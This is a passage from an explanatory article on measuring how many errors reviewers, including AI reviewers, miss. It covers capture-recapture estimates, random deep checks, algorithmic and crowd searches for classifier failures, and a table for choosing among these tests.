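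Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, warned that a method with occasional extreme errors is hard to trust even if it is usually accurate. The basic formula gave no estimate for 29% of the pairs of inspectors, presumably because the two inspectors had found no defects in common.

A rough estimate may still be useful for deciding whether to inspect something again. In simulations by El Emam and Laitenberger, a version of capture-recapture for two inspectors of different ability led to better decisions than never inspecting again, though that is a low standard. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) cites a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of their estimates was zero. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found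 that most software research on the method had evaluated it, and that experience from practical use was lacking.

Capture-recapture can be tested on current AI reviewers with the results from MathErrataBench. GPT-6 Astra found 555 problems, and six models with openly available weights together found 526. All 11 models together found 645, so those two lists must share at least 436. The formula then estimates a total of at most 670, which would leave at most 25 problems unfound. At least 72 were actually left, so the method would have accounted for about a third of them at best and made the AI reviewers look more thorough than they were.

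### Random deep checks

To find errors where nobody thought to look, a team can list all its work, draw a random sample, and examine each sampled piece far more thoroughly than usual. It could, for instance, use stronger tests like those for the Django patches. Auditors use random samples for the same reason. The team doesn't need to know beforehand where errors are likely to be, although the checker still needs to know what an error looks like.

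Suppose a team checks 300 randomly chosen pieces and finds no errors. If 1% of all pieces contained an error, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the pieces contain an error. In a project with 10,000 pieces, up to about 100 could still be faulty.

At two hours each, 300 checks take 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of one person's time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks that find no errors. If each piece is a whole change, checking it may take much longer than two hours.

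Random checks are also a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If one piece in 10,000 contains a flaw that exposes customers' payment details, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. The team can check risky work more often and still choose at random. It might check one in five changes to the payment code and one in fifty of the rest. When it estimates the total, it would then count each error found in the payment code as five and each error found elsewhere as fifty. But every change, even one that seems harmless, needs some chance of being selected.

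The 1% limit holds only if the checker recognises every error. If the checker recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%. For a kind of error the checker would never recognise, no number of checks can set a limit. Someone who doesn't know how long card payments normally take could study the shortened timeout for an hour and still approve it. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates of the defect rate when inspectors miss some defects, but these cannot reveal a kind of defect that every inspector would overlook.

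Deep checks can also measure how well ordinary review detects natural errors. Suppose reviewers find errors in 60 of 1,000 changes and approve the other 940. The team then deeply checks a random sample of 200 approved changes and finds errors in four, or 2%. This suggests that about 19 of the 940 are faulty, so the reviewers caught 60 of about 79 faulty changes, a detection rate of 76%. Because the estimate is based on only four errors, the 95% range is wide, from about 56% to 92%. But unlike the rate from a seeded test, this estimate doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the errors are.

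### Searching for unknown failures

Researchers have also had people look for rare failures. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) asked people to submit cases that would fool a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, such as web pages with and without hate speech. To find *unknown unknowns*, the cases a classifier gets wrong while confident that it is right, they paid more when the model was more confident in its wrong answer. This turned up more errors than standard tests did, and many more of the confident ones. Many of the errors belonged to groups of related cases that the model had missed completely, so one discovery could lead to others.

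People who search this way still depend on their own ideas about what might fool the model. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), uses an algorithm to choose the cases instead. The algorithm divides the data into groups of similar items on which the model is similarly confident, and a person labels a few items from each group. The algorithm then takes more items from groups where the model was wrong, while still sampling the others occasionally. In one example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels white dogs as cats. Once the search finds one white dog, it is more likely to check similar pictures.

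In experiments on text and images, this method found more high-confidence errors than simpler ways of choosing the same number of cases. Because it also returns to other groups, it doesn't search only where it has already found errors, as some reviewers do. It works best when errors cluster, as AI errors in software do, but only if the algorithm can measure what the errors have in common.

More recent test sets also select errors that models miss. For part of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert subtle bugs into programs, confirmed the bugs with tests, and kept 325 programs in which GPT-4 missed the bug. The contractors who made bugs for CriticGPT also looked for ones that a critic would sometimes miss. These test sets are useful because they are difficult, but the selection distorts the results. GPT-4 had initially missed all 325 bugs by design, so that failure rate can't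 be used to estimate how often it misses bugs in general.

The same limit applies to any deliberate search. If people submit 1,000 web pages and the classifier gets 300 of them wrong, the 30% error rate mostly reflects their skill at choosing pages that fool it. They have shown that these failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety, since the searchers may have missed the inputs that cause failures.

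### Choosing a test

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can our reviewers find this kind of error? | Seeded errors | The planted errors may not resemble real ones |
| Can they find errors that arose in real work? | Collected natural errors | Somebody had to notice the errors first |
| How many errors did two reviewers miss in the places they both searched? | Capture-recapture | Shared habits make the estimate too low |
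| How common are errors in approved work? | Random deep checks | The cost is high, and the checker may not recognise an error |
| Can this system fail in ways we haven't thought of? | Deliberate search | The result is not an error rate |

A team can also use one test to improve another. It can hide a few seeded errors among the pieces for a deep check to see how many the checkers recognise, and it can base its next set of seeded errors on those that deep checks reveal. For example, the team that put 90 of its 100 seeded errors in the expected places might learn from deep checks that half of its real errors were elsewhere. It could then plant 50 in the expected places and 50 elsewhere, and with the same reviewers its test would give a detection rate of about 50% instead of 82%.
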